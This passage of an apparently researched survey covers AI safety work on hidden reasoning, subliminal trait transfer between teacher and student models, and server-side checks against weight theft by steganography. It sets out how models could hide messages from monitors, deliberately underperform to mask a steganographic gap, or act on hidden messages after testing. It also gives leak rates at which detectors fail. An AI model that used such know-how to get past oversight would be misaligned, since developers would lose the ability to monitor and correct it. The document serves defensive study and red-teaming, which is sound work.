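Lanham and colleagues ran the first such test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on. It did not see the question, so it could not improve the argument by solving the problem itself. The original model then completed the reasoning and answered. The researchers did not paraphrase the whole reasoning because its last sentences usually state the answer, which any paraphrase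 would repeat.

Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy on almost all of the tasks. This result is most informative for the algebra problems, where writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven tasks, writing out the reasoning changed accuracy by less than five percentage points, and on one of those it lowered accuracy, so there was little benefit for a code in the wording to explain. The chains of thought were also short, averaging four sentences.

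Later models write far more. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Fabien Roger tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length in a "scratchpad" before answering. Roger had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 of these scratchpads, all of which had reached the right answer to a math problem. Roger then trained one copy of the base model, the version of Claude 3.7 from before it learned to reason this way, to imitate the paraphrases, and another copy to imitate the originals. If the originals had relied on a code in the wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

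On MATH, a standard set of math problems, the two copies scored almost the same. Two further controls show that the scratchpads mattered. A copy trained to leave its scratchpad empty did poorly, and so did one trained to fill it by counting from 1 to 3,000, which gave it room to compute without writing any reasoning.

A commenter on the post asked how Roger knew that the model used no code, rather than that the paraphraser had failed to break one. For instance, if the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, a code based on lists would survive in a new form. Roger had tried to prevent this by giving the paraphraser rules for a standard style and having it vary some choices at random. Judging from the paraphrases, Roger assumed that they had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. Encoded reasoning could then account for at most five times the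 observed loss, or about 7 percentage points, while writing out the reasoning added more than 50. Roger would be very concerned by a loss of about 5 points in a future model, since encoded reasoning could then account for as many as 25.

The choice of paraphraser is another weak point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closely related to the model under test, and another reader suggested that it might preserve a code both models had learned. Roger thought this very unlikely. Roger had also tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would have been easier to trust, but gave up because it was very hard to get it to paraphrase long texts.

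Roger also explored the more direct approach of paraphrasing each paragraph while the model is still reasoning. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without any paraphrasing. A drop after paraphrasing might therefore come only from the unfamiliar format distracting the model. The defence interrupts the model in the same way, so it may reduce accuracy more than Roger and Greenblatt measured in their experiment. A reader of the post suggested that training the model to work with a paraphraser might prevent this loss.

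### Results on newer models

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) that Anthropic is the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the subject, titled "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that training on paraphrased scratchpads again did not harm performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section with the same title.

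This method cannot fully rule out a hidden code because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, both possible results are hard to interpret. If the two trained copies do equally well, the paraphraser may have left the code intact, or the base model may have failed to learn it from a limited number of examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have dropped ordinary steps, or its style may be harder to learn from. The test also measures only whether the wording helps with the chosen task. If a model hid notes about something else in its solutions to mathematical problems, removing the notes would not lower its score.

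*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) compares how easily models learn to hide a known message in ordinary text, to reason in an openly unreadable form, and to reason in a hidden form while the text looks innocent. The third was harder to learn than the other two. The paper reports no known earlier demonstration of it, and the nearest result it cites is a model that tracked one two-valued variable through a few updates. This suggests that hidden messages are a more immediate concern than hidden reasoning, and that for hidden messages the slow build-up of a few bits per kilobyte matters most.

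Models are getting better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Anthropic describes its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable it has tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking, the company's name for the chain of thought. A model with that much control could hide an incriminating step without using a code, by leaving it out of its reasoning, and a paraphraser could not restore it.

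### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a way to measure hidden information without paraphrasing, by comparing what two readers can do with the same text. The Receiver knows the code, if there is one. For encoded reasoning, this is the untrusted model itself. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Older definitions compare a suspicious text with normal text, which requires a sample of a model's reasoning that is certain to be free of codes, and nobody has one.

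Both readers attempt a task, first without the text and then with it. Let I_rec be the improvement in the Receiver's score and I_sen the improvement in the Sentinel's. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

When both improvements are positive and the Receiver's is larger, dividing the gap by I_rec gives the share of the useful information that only the Receiver can use. A gap of zero means the Sentinel gets as much out of the text as the Receiver does, so even if the text contains a code, the code hides nothing useful for that task.

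In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that had never seen the code gained only about 4 points, so about 92% of the useful information was hidden from it. A Sentinel that had learned "Sun" and "Moon" but not the other two words gained 37 points, and the hidden share fell to 29%.

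The gap depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues used a simple cipher to disguise the words but not the numbers in some mathematical reasoning. The Sentinel could still use the text to find the answers, so the gap for that task was close to zero. But the gap was large for detecting remarks that showed the model recognized it was being tested. A developer who checked only the answers would have concluded that the text contained no hidden information.

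A paraphraser can close the gap by destroying the hidden information, as Roger and Greenblatt intended, or by translating it so that the Sentinel can read it too. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for closing the gap and penalising it whenever the Receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to the Sentinel. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap did not come as close to eliminating it. Translation has the advantage of showing developers what the model was hiding, but the method has so far been demonstrated only on a code with four words.

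The weakness of trusted models is again a problem when this method is applied to the strongest models, because the Sentinel should be about as capable as the Receiver and developers may not have a trusted model that good. A weaker Sentinel may miss something because it is hidden or just because it is difficult, and the gap does not distinguish the two. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels of different strengths. The model family may also matter. When they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models share tendencies that help them decode each other's reasoning. If so, Roger's readers had some reason to worry about a paraphraser from the same family.

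An untrusted model could also hide the gap by deliberately performing no better with the text than the Sentinel does. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult if the developers kept the Sentinel's identity secret, because the model would not know what level of performance to match. They have no such answer for a model that reads a hidden message during the test but acts on it only after the test has ended, which would also show no gap.

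## Training data rewritten before another model learns from it

Developers often train one AI model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. One reason is to give a small, cheap model some of a larger one's skill. If the teacher is untrusted, its text can do harm without anyone running or even reading it, because the student may learn the teacher's bad habits along with its skill. Developers could have a rebuilder rewrite the text before the student trains on it. Filtering can already remove examples that openly express a bad habit, so rewriting is mainly of interest for habits that no single example shows.

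### A preference learned from lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the rest. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on fairly few examples.) This student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

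Computer code and written-out solutions to maths problems also transmitted preferences. A preference for owls is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Students trained on its number sequences became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

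### Why the starting weights matter

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and each usually affects many outputs. A tiny model might have two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. The numbers it writes depend on u + v, while its preference for owls depends only on u. Giving the teacher this preference raises its u to 1, so its sum also rises to 1.

The student starts from the same weights and trains only to match the sum. Both weights affect the sum equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data contained nothing about owls. If a different student's numbers depended on v alone, training it to match the teacher would raise v to 1 and leave u at 0.

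Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a teacher and student with the same starting weights. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training examples respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

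d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore leads toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects these outputs, whatever they are about, and it can never lead away from the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar one-step derivation.

The proof guarantees less than the experiments found. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers only the first training step, and later steps may no longer move the student toward the teacher if the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point. The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions.

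### Faithful paraphrases by a biased paraphraser

Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether a teacher model can pass on a trait through the wording of ordinary sentences when it has no control over their meaning. They told the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences that another model had written on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. They instructed the teacher to paraphrase faithfully and told it that its own views were irrelevant.

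A second model scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less, along with any that contained words connected with the animal. A third model rechecked samples of the accepted paraphrases for dolphins and eagles and rejected only about 2%.

The students were also copies of GPT-4.1 nano. Each trained on 10,000 paraphrases, then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. For comparison, the researchers trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher that had not been told to love anything, so any side effect of paraphrasing itself should appear in that student too.

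The paraphrases from the teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points over the comparison student. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the same kind of teacher paraphrase insults to its favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Training a student on these paraphrases still raised its preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, and the equivalent test with eagles showed a 12.8-point rise. The teachers softened the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases the researchers checked. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so the student was not just responding to frequent mentions of dolphins.

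The experiment covered one model and one kind of trait. No human checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so Gisler and colleagues could not completely rule out subtle differences.

In this experiment the original sentences were harmless, and the trait came from the teacher model that paraphrased them. Fidelity checks did not detect it because they compare each paraphrase only with its original. The teacher tended to choose some faithful paraphrases over others, and that pattern of choices carried the trait. Such a pattern can carry information even when every paraphrase gets a perfect fidelity score.

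A rewriter therefore has to be trustworthy as well as accurate, and accuracy tests do not show that it is trustworthy. Having an untrusted model clean up its own text gives developers little protection, however closely they check the result against the original.

### One direction inside the model

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A steering vector is a fixed direction in that space. Adding it to the activations shifts the model's behaviour in a particular way, such as making it more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

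In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that an instruction to love cats affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that the student learns nearly the same vector. The vector makes the teacher mention cats more often and slightly changes its unrelated choices, such as which number to write next. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the altered numbers. The student learns the vector as it learns to reproduce those numbers, so it also acquires the preference for cats.

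This would also explain why traits rarely pass between different models. Each model has its own direction for "cat", so the traces one model leaves in the numbers it generates do not match another model's direction for cats.

Blank and colleagues measured the teacher's direction as the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction. They measured the student's direction as the average difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning. As training went on, the student's direction became steadily more like the teacher's. They then tested whether each direction was sufficient to produce the preference and whether it was necessary for it:

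| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the student's direction sufficient? | Added it to the original model, with no fine-tuning | The preference rose significantly |
| Is the student's direction necessary? | Reset the student's activations along it to the original model's values | More than half of the preference disappeared |
| Is the teacher's direction sufficient? | Generated training data by adding it to the original model, with no instruction about cats | New students acquired the preference |
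| Is the teacher's direction necessary? | Kept the instruction but removed the direction while generating the data | New students acquired almost none of the preference |

They repeated the tests on paraphrased text, using a teacher model with a preference for tigers, and again found that a single direction accounted for most of the effect.

The theory also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences whose direction had a strong effect on the original model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction had no effect, and students did not learn the preference. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, since removing the student's direction left some of its preference in place.

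### Small traces in thousands of examples

Suppose a teacher with some hidden preference writes "so" instead of "therefore" 52% of the time, while an ordinary teacher does this 50% of the time. Nobody could tell the two apart from ten paragraphs. Over 10,000 such choices, the first teacher writes "so" about 5,200 times and the second about 5,000. Chance would typically shift each count by about 50, so a difference of 200 is unmistakable. The difference caused by a consistent tendency grows in proportion to the number of examples, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

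Training adds up small tendencies in a similar way. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient (the direction in which training examples push the model) on the teacher's number sequences had a small but consistent component along the teacher's direction.

Whether that component accumulates depends on the training method. When Blank and colleagues used plain gradient descent, a few parts of the model with very large gradients outweighed it, and the preference did not transfer. The preference did transfer when they used Adam, a common method that scales the update to each weight separately.

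Very little information has to get through the rewriting. Picking one animal out of 32 takes 5 bits, or 0.0005 bits per example over 10,000 examples. Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser let through up to about 2 bits per answer, which is 4,000 times as much. A paraphraser that disrupts hidden reasoning may therefore still let through too much information to clean training data.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to places in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding those places from training eliminates the effect. But a person reading the text cannot find them, because each choice looks normal.

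### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is too unstable to pass on traits reliably. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three open models.

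The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. In one experiment the teacher preferred wolves, which the original model named in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one.

Accidental transfer looks less likely after these results than it did after the first experiments, but it remains a concern. LoRA is widely used because it needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The 19-point increase for dolphins and some of Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training details OpenAI does not publish.

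### A clean rewriter for an untrusted author

Developers are more likely to have an untrusted author and a clean rewriter, the reverse of Gisler's experiment. If only the author's wording carries the trait, a rewriter that words the text independently should remove most of it. Using a rewriter with a different base model from the student's should also help, because any traits the rewriter has would be less likely to transfer. But a list of numbers cannot be paraphrased, because changing the numbers changes the content.

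In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the instructions that accompanied each maths problem but left the teacher's solutions unchanged. They report that students often still acquired the trait. This shows that rewriting the questions is not enough, but it does not show what rewriting the answers would do.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that a trait can survive even when another model has paraphrased every sample in the training data. A faithful paraphrase preserves meaning, so it also preserves any trait that the meaning carries.

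Writing new answers can remove more than paraphrasing the old ones. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that a developer has bought data for the same task from several independent suppliers. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of a base model on each supplier's data.
2. Throw away the suppliers' answers and have the copies jointly write new ones, one token at a time, following only the changes on which they agree.
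3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

In one version of the second step, the method changes a token's probability only if all the copies changed it in the same direction, and it uses the smallest change. Suppose the base model gives some number a 10% chance of coming next. One copy raises this to 16%, and the other leaves it at 10%. The method keeps 10%, whereas averaging would give 13% and preserve half of the first supplier's influence. If the two copies raise the chance of a useful word from 1% to 80% and 90%, the method uses 80%. The method then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

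Narang and colleagues tested this with data from two suppliers. Both datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but one also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. The final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke. Its combined rate of naming the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher than the base model's.

Each copy that helped write the new answers had learned from tainted data, so the method does not depend on any one of them being trustworthy. Developers do have to trust the base model and trust that the suppliers are independent. A single attacker who poses as several suppliers can create false agreement. Narang and colleagues also did not test suppliers who tailor their data to the method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that the method does not stop subliminal learning from any individual dataset.

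Requiring agreement can also remove useful behaviour. In another test, one of four suppliers left out the jokes, and requiring all four copies to agree removed them from all 128 test answers. Requiring only three to agree restored them in 104. But when three of the four copies had trained on bad medical advice, the three-copy rule let through 36 bad answers out of 80.

Developers can also change the training instead of the data. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalise the student model when its predictions differ from the base model's. The penalty is largest at the start of training and fades to zero. In their tests on maths solutions, this cut the average increase in the unwanted preference from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. Maths accuracy rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty.

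The penalty reduced maths performance more in a test where the teacher wrote its solutions in French. With ordinary training, the student answered about 75% of English questions in French and solved 59% of the maths problems. The penalty brought the French answers back to their original rate of 5.5%, but the student solved only 52% of the problems. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably make misalignment transfer in the models they used, so they could not test whether the penalty prevents the transfer.

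### Checking the source and the student

Neither reading the data nor paraphrasing it is reliable, so Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits. A teacher with a preference for dolphins may write flawless sentences about microscopes, but it will probably name dolphins when asked for its favourite animal. Direct questions would work less well on a teacher that conceals its traits.

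Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of origin with audits of the dataset as a whole and of the trained model. Their audits of trained models detected the problem only some of the time. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that gradients could help with auditing datasets. They found that the gradients from a steered teacher's data correlated with the steering vector, so a developer might detect a trait before training a student on that data.

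An auditor can miss a trait in the student by asking the wrong questions or using the wrong system prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Nief's student showed a 12.9% preference for wolves with an empty system prompt, only slightly above normal, but 50.4% with the prompt from training. An auditor who used only the empty prompt could easily have missed the stronger preference.

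## Replies recomputed on a trusted server

In 2025 Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues proposed a way for an AI company to prove that its own model wrote a reply, as a defence against theft of the model's weights. A trusted server recomputes some of the replies and checks that users received the words the model should have produced.

The untrusted party here is the inference server, the computer that runs the model and answers users, rather than the model itself. Suppose an attacker controls the server and wants to copy the weights, which can fill a terabyte. Companies can limit how much data leaves a data centre by most routes, and Anthropic has adopted such limits, but they cannot cap the replies without cutting off their customers. The attacker can therefore use steganography to hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary replies, and an accomplice posing as a customer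 can collect them.

### One seed, one reply

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and an ordinary program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so the first token covers 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8 and the third 0.8 to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.62, the program writes the second token, because 0.62 falls in that token's range.

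The program computes the draw from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same series of draws. Anyone who knows the seed and the probabilities can work out that the second token was the only correct choice, so an attacker can send log₂(1) = 0 bits through it. Without the seed, any of the three tokens would look normal, and an attacker could send up to log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits by choosing among them.

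### Why honest reruns differ slightly

A second computer rarely calculates exactly the same probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is processing.

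According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, language model services give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt at temperature 0, produced 80 different outputs.

These differences seldom change a given token. If the end of the first token's stretch moves from 0.5 to 0.501, a draw of 0.5004 selects the first token instead of the second, but a draw of 0.62 is unaffected. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed replies from the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible candidates.

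Rinberg and colleagues score each token by how likely an honest server would have been to write it, given the usual rounding differences. In one version of the score, they blur the draw u into a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a token's stretch runs from a to b, its score is the share of the curve that lies over that stretch:

L = Φ((b − u)/σ) − Φ((a − u)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.01 and a draw of 0.62, the second token scores almost exactly 1 and the other two almost 0. With a draw of 0.505, the first token scores 0.31 and the second 0.69, so an honest server could have produced either token.

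The verifier accepts every token that scores above some threshold, and an attacker who wants to escape notice has to choose among those. If position t has |Aₜ| acceptable tokens, the whole reply can carry at most

C = Σ log₂|Aₜ| bits.

If a 1,000-token reply has two acceptable tokens at 20 positions and only one at every other position, an attacker can encode at most 20 bits in it. A lower threshold causes fewer false alarms but gives the attacker more acceptable tokens to choose from.

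### Why checking costs less than writing

A model has to write one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole reply and can process every position at once, which uses the chip more efficiently. Karvonen and colleagues say that chips often handle three to five times as many tokens per second this way. Checking every reply would then take a fifth to a third as much chip time as writing it.

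The verifier calculates each position from the words the server sent. If it generated its own reply instead, one harmless difference, such as "the cat sat beside" for "the cat sat on", would change the rest of the sentence, and all the later tokens would look wrong.

The company only needs to check a random sample of replies to catch large-scale theft. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, checking 460 random replies gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that does, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.01. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for every 200,000 inference chips would be enough. Sampling protects small secrets much less. If the company checks one reply in 10,000, a thief who needs only one reply to send an encryption key has a 99.99% chance of avoiding the check.

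### What the company has to trust

The verification server has its own copy of the weights and the serving software. It does not have to be fast, so engineers can keep its code simple and cut the server off almost completely from other networks. For each reply, it needs a log of the input, output, seed and model version.

That log must record what users received, because a hijacked server could send one reply and log another. The attacker must not be able to edit the log later or predict which replies the company will check. The verification server also holds the weights, so the company has to stop them from leaking through it too, for example by letting it send only its verdicts. The bound covers only the choice of tokens, not the timing of replies.

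The attacker must not be able to choose the seeds either. If a compromised server could try 1,024 seeds and send the reply that best encoded its hidden message, it could leak about 10 bits per reply, and every token would still pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want a trusted system to generate the seeds.

Keeping the seeds secret further limits the leak. The basic bound assumes that the attacker and the accomplice both know the seeds, so the attacker could look ahead and steer a reply toward positions with several acceptable tokens. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter bound for when each draw also depends on the preceding tokens and a secret key, and the attacker can obtain only a limited number of draws. Under this bound, if 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, the leak is at most slightly over 0.02 bits per token.

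When the company checks a sample of replies after sending them, the verification server is only a monitor. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest holding each reply until it passes the check and generating a new one if it fails. This is closer to rebuilding, because the company sends only text that the trusted server can reproduce. However, users have to wait for the check.

### How much still gets out

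Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on several open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. In their main result, on Qwen3-30B, it limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum while wrongly flagging fewer than one in 10,000 legitimate tokens. At that limit, a thief who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days.

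These figures are upper limits, and a real thief would probably leak less. They assume, for example, that the accomplice has an exact copy of the model's probabilities. But the factor of 200 overstates the check's benefit, because it is measured against a server that ignores the model and chooses freely from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. That server could send log₂(150,000) ≈ 17 bits per token, but its replies would be gibberish, and a simple filter would catch them. A thief who hides data in readable text sends far fewer bits per token even without the check. If readable text left room for 1 bit per token, the check would reduce that to about 0.086 bits, a factor of 12.

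The bound is weaker when the attacker also chooses the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports a slowdown of 60 to 118 times in tests with such prompts, compared with 146 to 254 times with ordinary ones. Qwen3-30B had the lowest figure in both cases.

The time a theft takes also depends on how much text the company sends out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that about 0.1 bits per token get past the check, and considers a cluster of 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second:

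200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate a terabyte takes about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, with the cluster at full capacity and the attacker controlling every reply. Even so, a company with a cluster that size could not rely on the check alone. Small secrets need far less text. At 0.1 bits per token, a 128-bit encryption key takes 1,280 tokens, or about two pages.

### Removing the rounding differences

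If reruns were identical, there would be only one acceptable token at every position, and the choice of tokens could carry no extra information. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one way to achieve this takes about 60% more computing. Later work suggests that it can take much less. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that a verifier can exactly reproduce the results of common serving software without slowing it down, if the verifier knows enough about how the server did the calculation and the software avoids certain operations. The verifier does not need the same type of chip, because Cankaya's program imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results in a large production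 model, reportedly with little overhead.

The company would still need the log, trusted seeds and a verification server, but it would no longer have to tolerate any mismatches.

The server can instead produce a cryptographic proof that it ran the right calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs that a verifier can check in 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights. But in the largest reported case, a single run of the model with its proof took about 13.9 hours, and the proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 parts.

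### Checking someone else's server

Customers can use the same kind of check to find out whether they are getting the model they pay for. Many companies run open models for others, and a provider can save money by quantizing a model, or storing its weights less precisely. Replies can also go wrong by accident, and Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and caused models to answer some English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

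Their main method, Token-DiFR, is designed for the way most serving software picks tokens. For each token i, the software takes the model's raw score ℓᵢ and adds a random number gᵢ computed from the seed:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here T is the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers matter. The software writes the token with the highest total. The verifier calculates the same totals and measures how far the received token's total is below the highest one. If "cat" has the highest total, 7.31, and the provider sent "dog", with 7.30, rounding could explain the difference, but a gap of 3 would be very hard to explain that way. The verifier caps each gap so that a single outlier can't dominate the average, then averages the gaps over many tokens.

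Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, using about a million tokens from each of nine configurations per model. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit quantized copies from the originals almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers treated several types of chip as legitimate, the standard version could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in Qwen3-30B.

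A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average. A provider can easily fool it by adjusting the temperature of an inferior copy of the model until the average looks right. Token-DiFR still detected the copies after this adjustment.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal activations. The provider compresses them into a short fingerprint and sends it with the reply. The method detects a 4-bit copy of the model after two tokens, but it does not prove that the model wrote the reply. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send the resulting fingerprint, which would match perfectly.

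Both methods require the weights, so customers cannot use them on closed models. To check ordinary replies with Token-DiFR, customers must also be able to set the seeds. This conflicts with the defence against theft, which works only if nobody working with the attacker can choose the seeds.

A failed check is not evidence of bad intent. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applied Token-DiFR to an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision but turns malicious when quantized. The method also flagged honest 4-bit copies as malicious.

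### Adding up evidence over many replies

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each company to decide when the scores justify an alarm. Setting that threshold is difficult because small error rates add up. If the check wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000, a server that writes 300 tokens per reply will cause a false alarm about once every 33 replies. A company that waits for stronger evidence may miss a patient thief who leaves very little evidence in any one reply.

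Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, keep a running tally of the evidence and update it after every reply. The verifier looks for a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were not nearly tied, since rounding is less likely to explain it. Let A be 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, and let q be a cautiously high estimate of how often honest replies contain one. The tally starts at 1, and each reply multiplies it by

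1 + λ(A − q)

The number λ controls how far one reply can move the tally, and the verifier sets it using only earlier replies. With q = 0.05 and λ = 10, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the tally by 10.5, and a reply without one halves it. If 5% of honest replies contain a mismatch, the average factor is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the tally does not grow on average. If a thief makes mismatches more common, the average factor rises above 1 and the tally grows on average.

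The tally behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and takes only fair or unfavourable bets. The chance of ever reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the gambler plays. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore raise an alarm when the tally reaches 200. They allow another 0.5% for the chance that q is too low, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if monitoring never stops. The full method averages seven tallies, each with a different definition of "nearly tied".

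The tests covered four models and, for each setting, used 1,000 random streams of 250 replies drawn from a pool of 250. When the attacker did not know the seeds, the method caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm.

For comparison, they also tried an alarm that sounded at the first token that Rinberg's rules classed as dangerous. Those rules require a dangerous token to be both unlikely given the seed and ranked low by the model. The alarm missed this attacker completely because the attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly. It also went off on nearly every honest stream, because the random draws sometimes lead an honest server to a low-ranked token.

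An attacker who knows the seeds is harder to catch because they can change tokens only at near-ties, where honest servers also differ. The table gives the share of streams that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught within 250 replies at three leak rates.

| Model | Slow leak | Medium leak | Fast leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits per token) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
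| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

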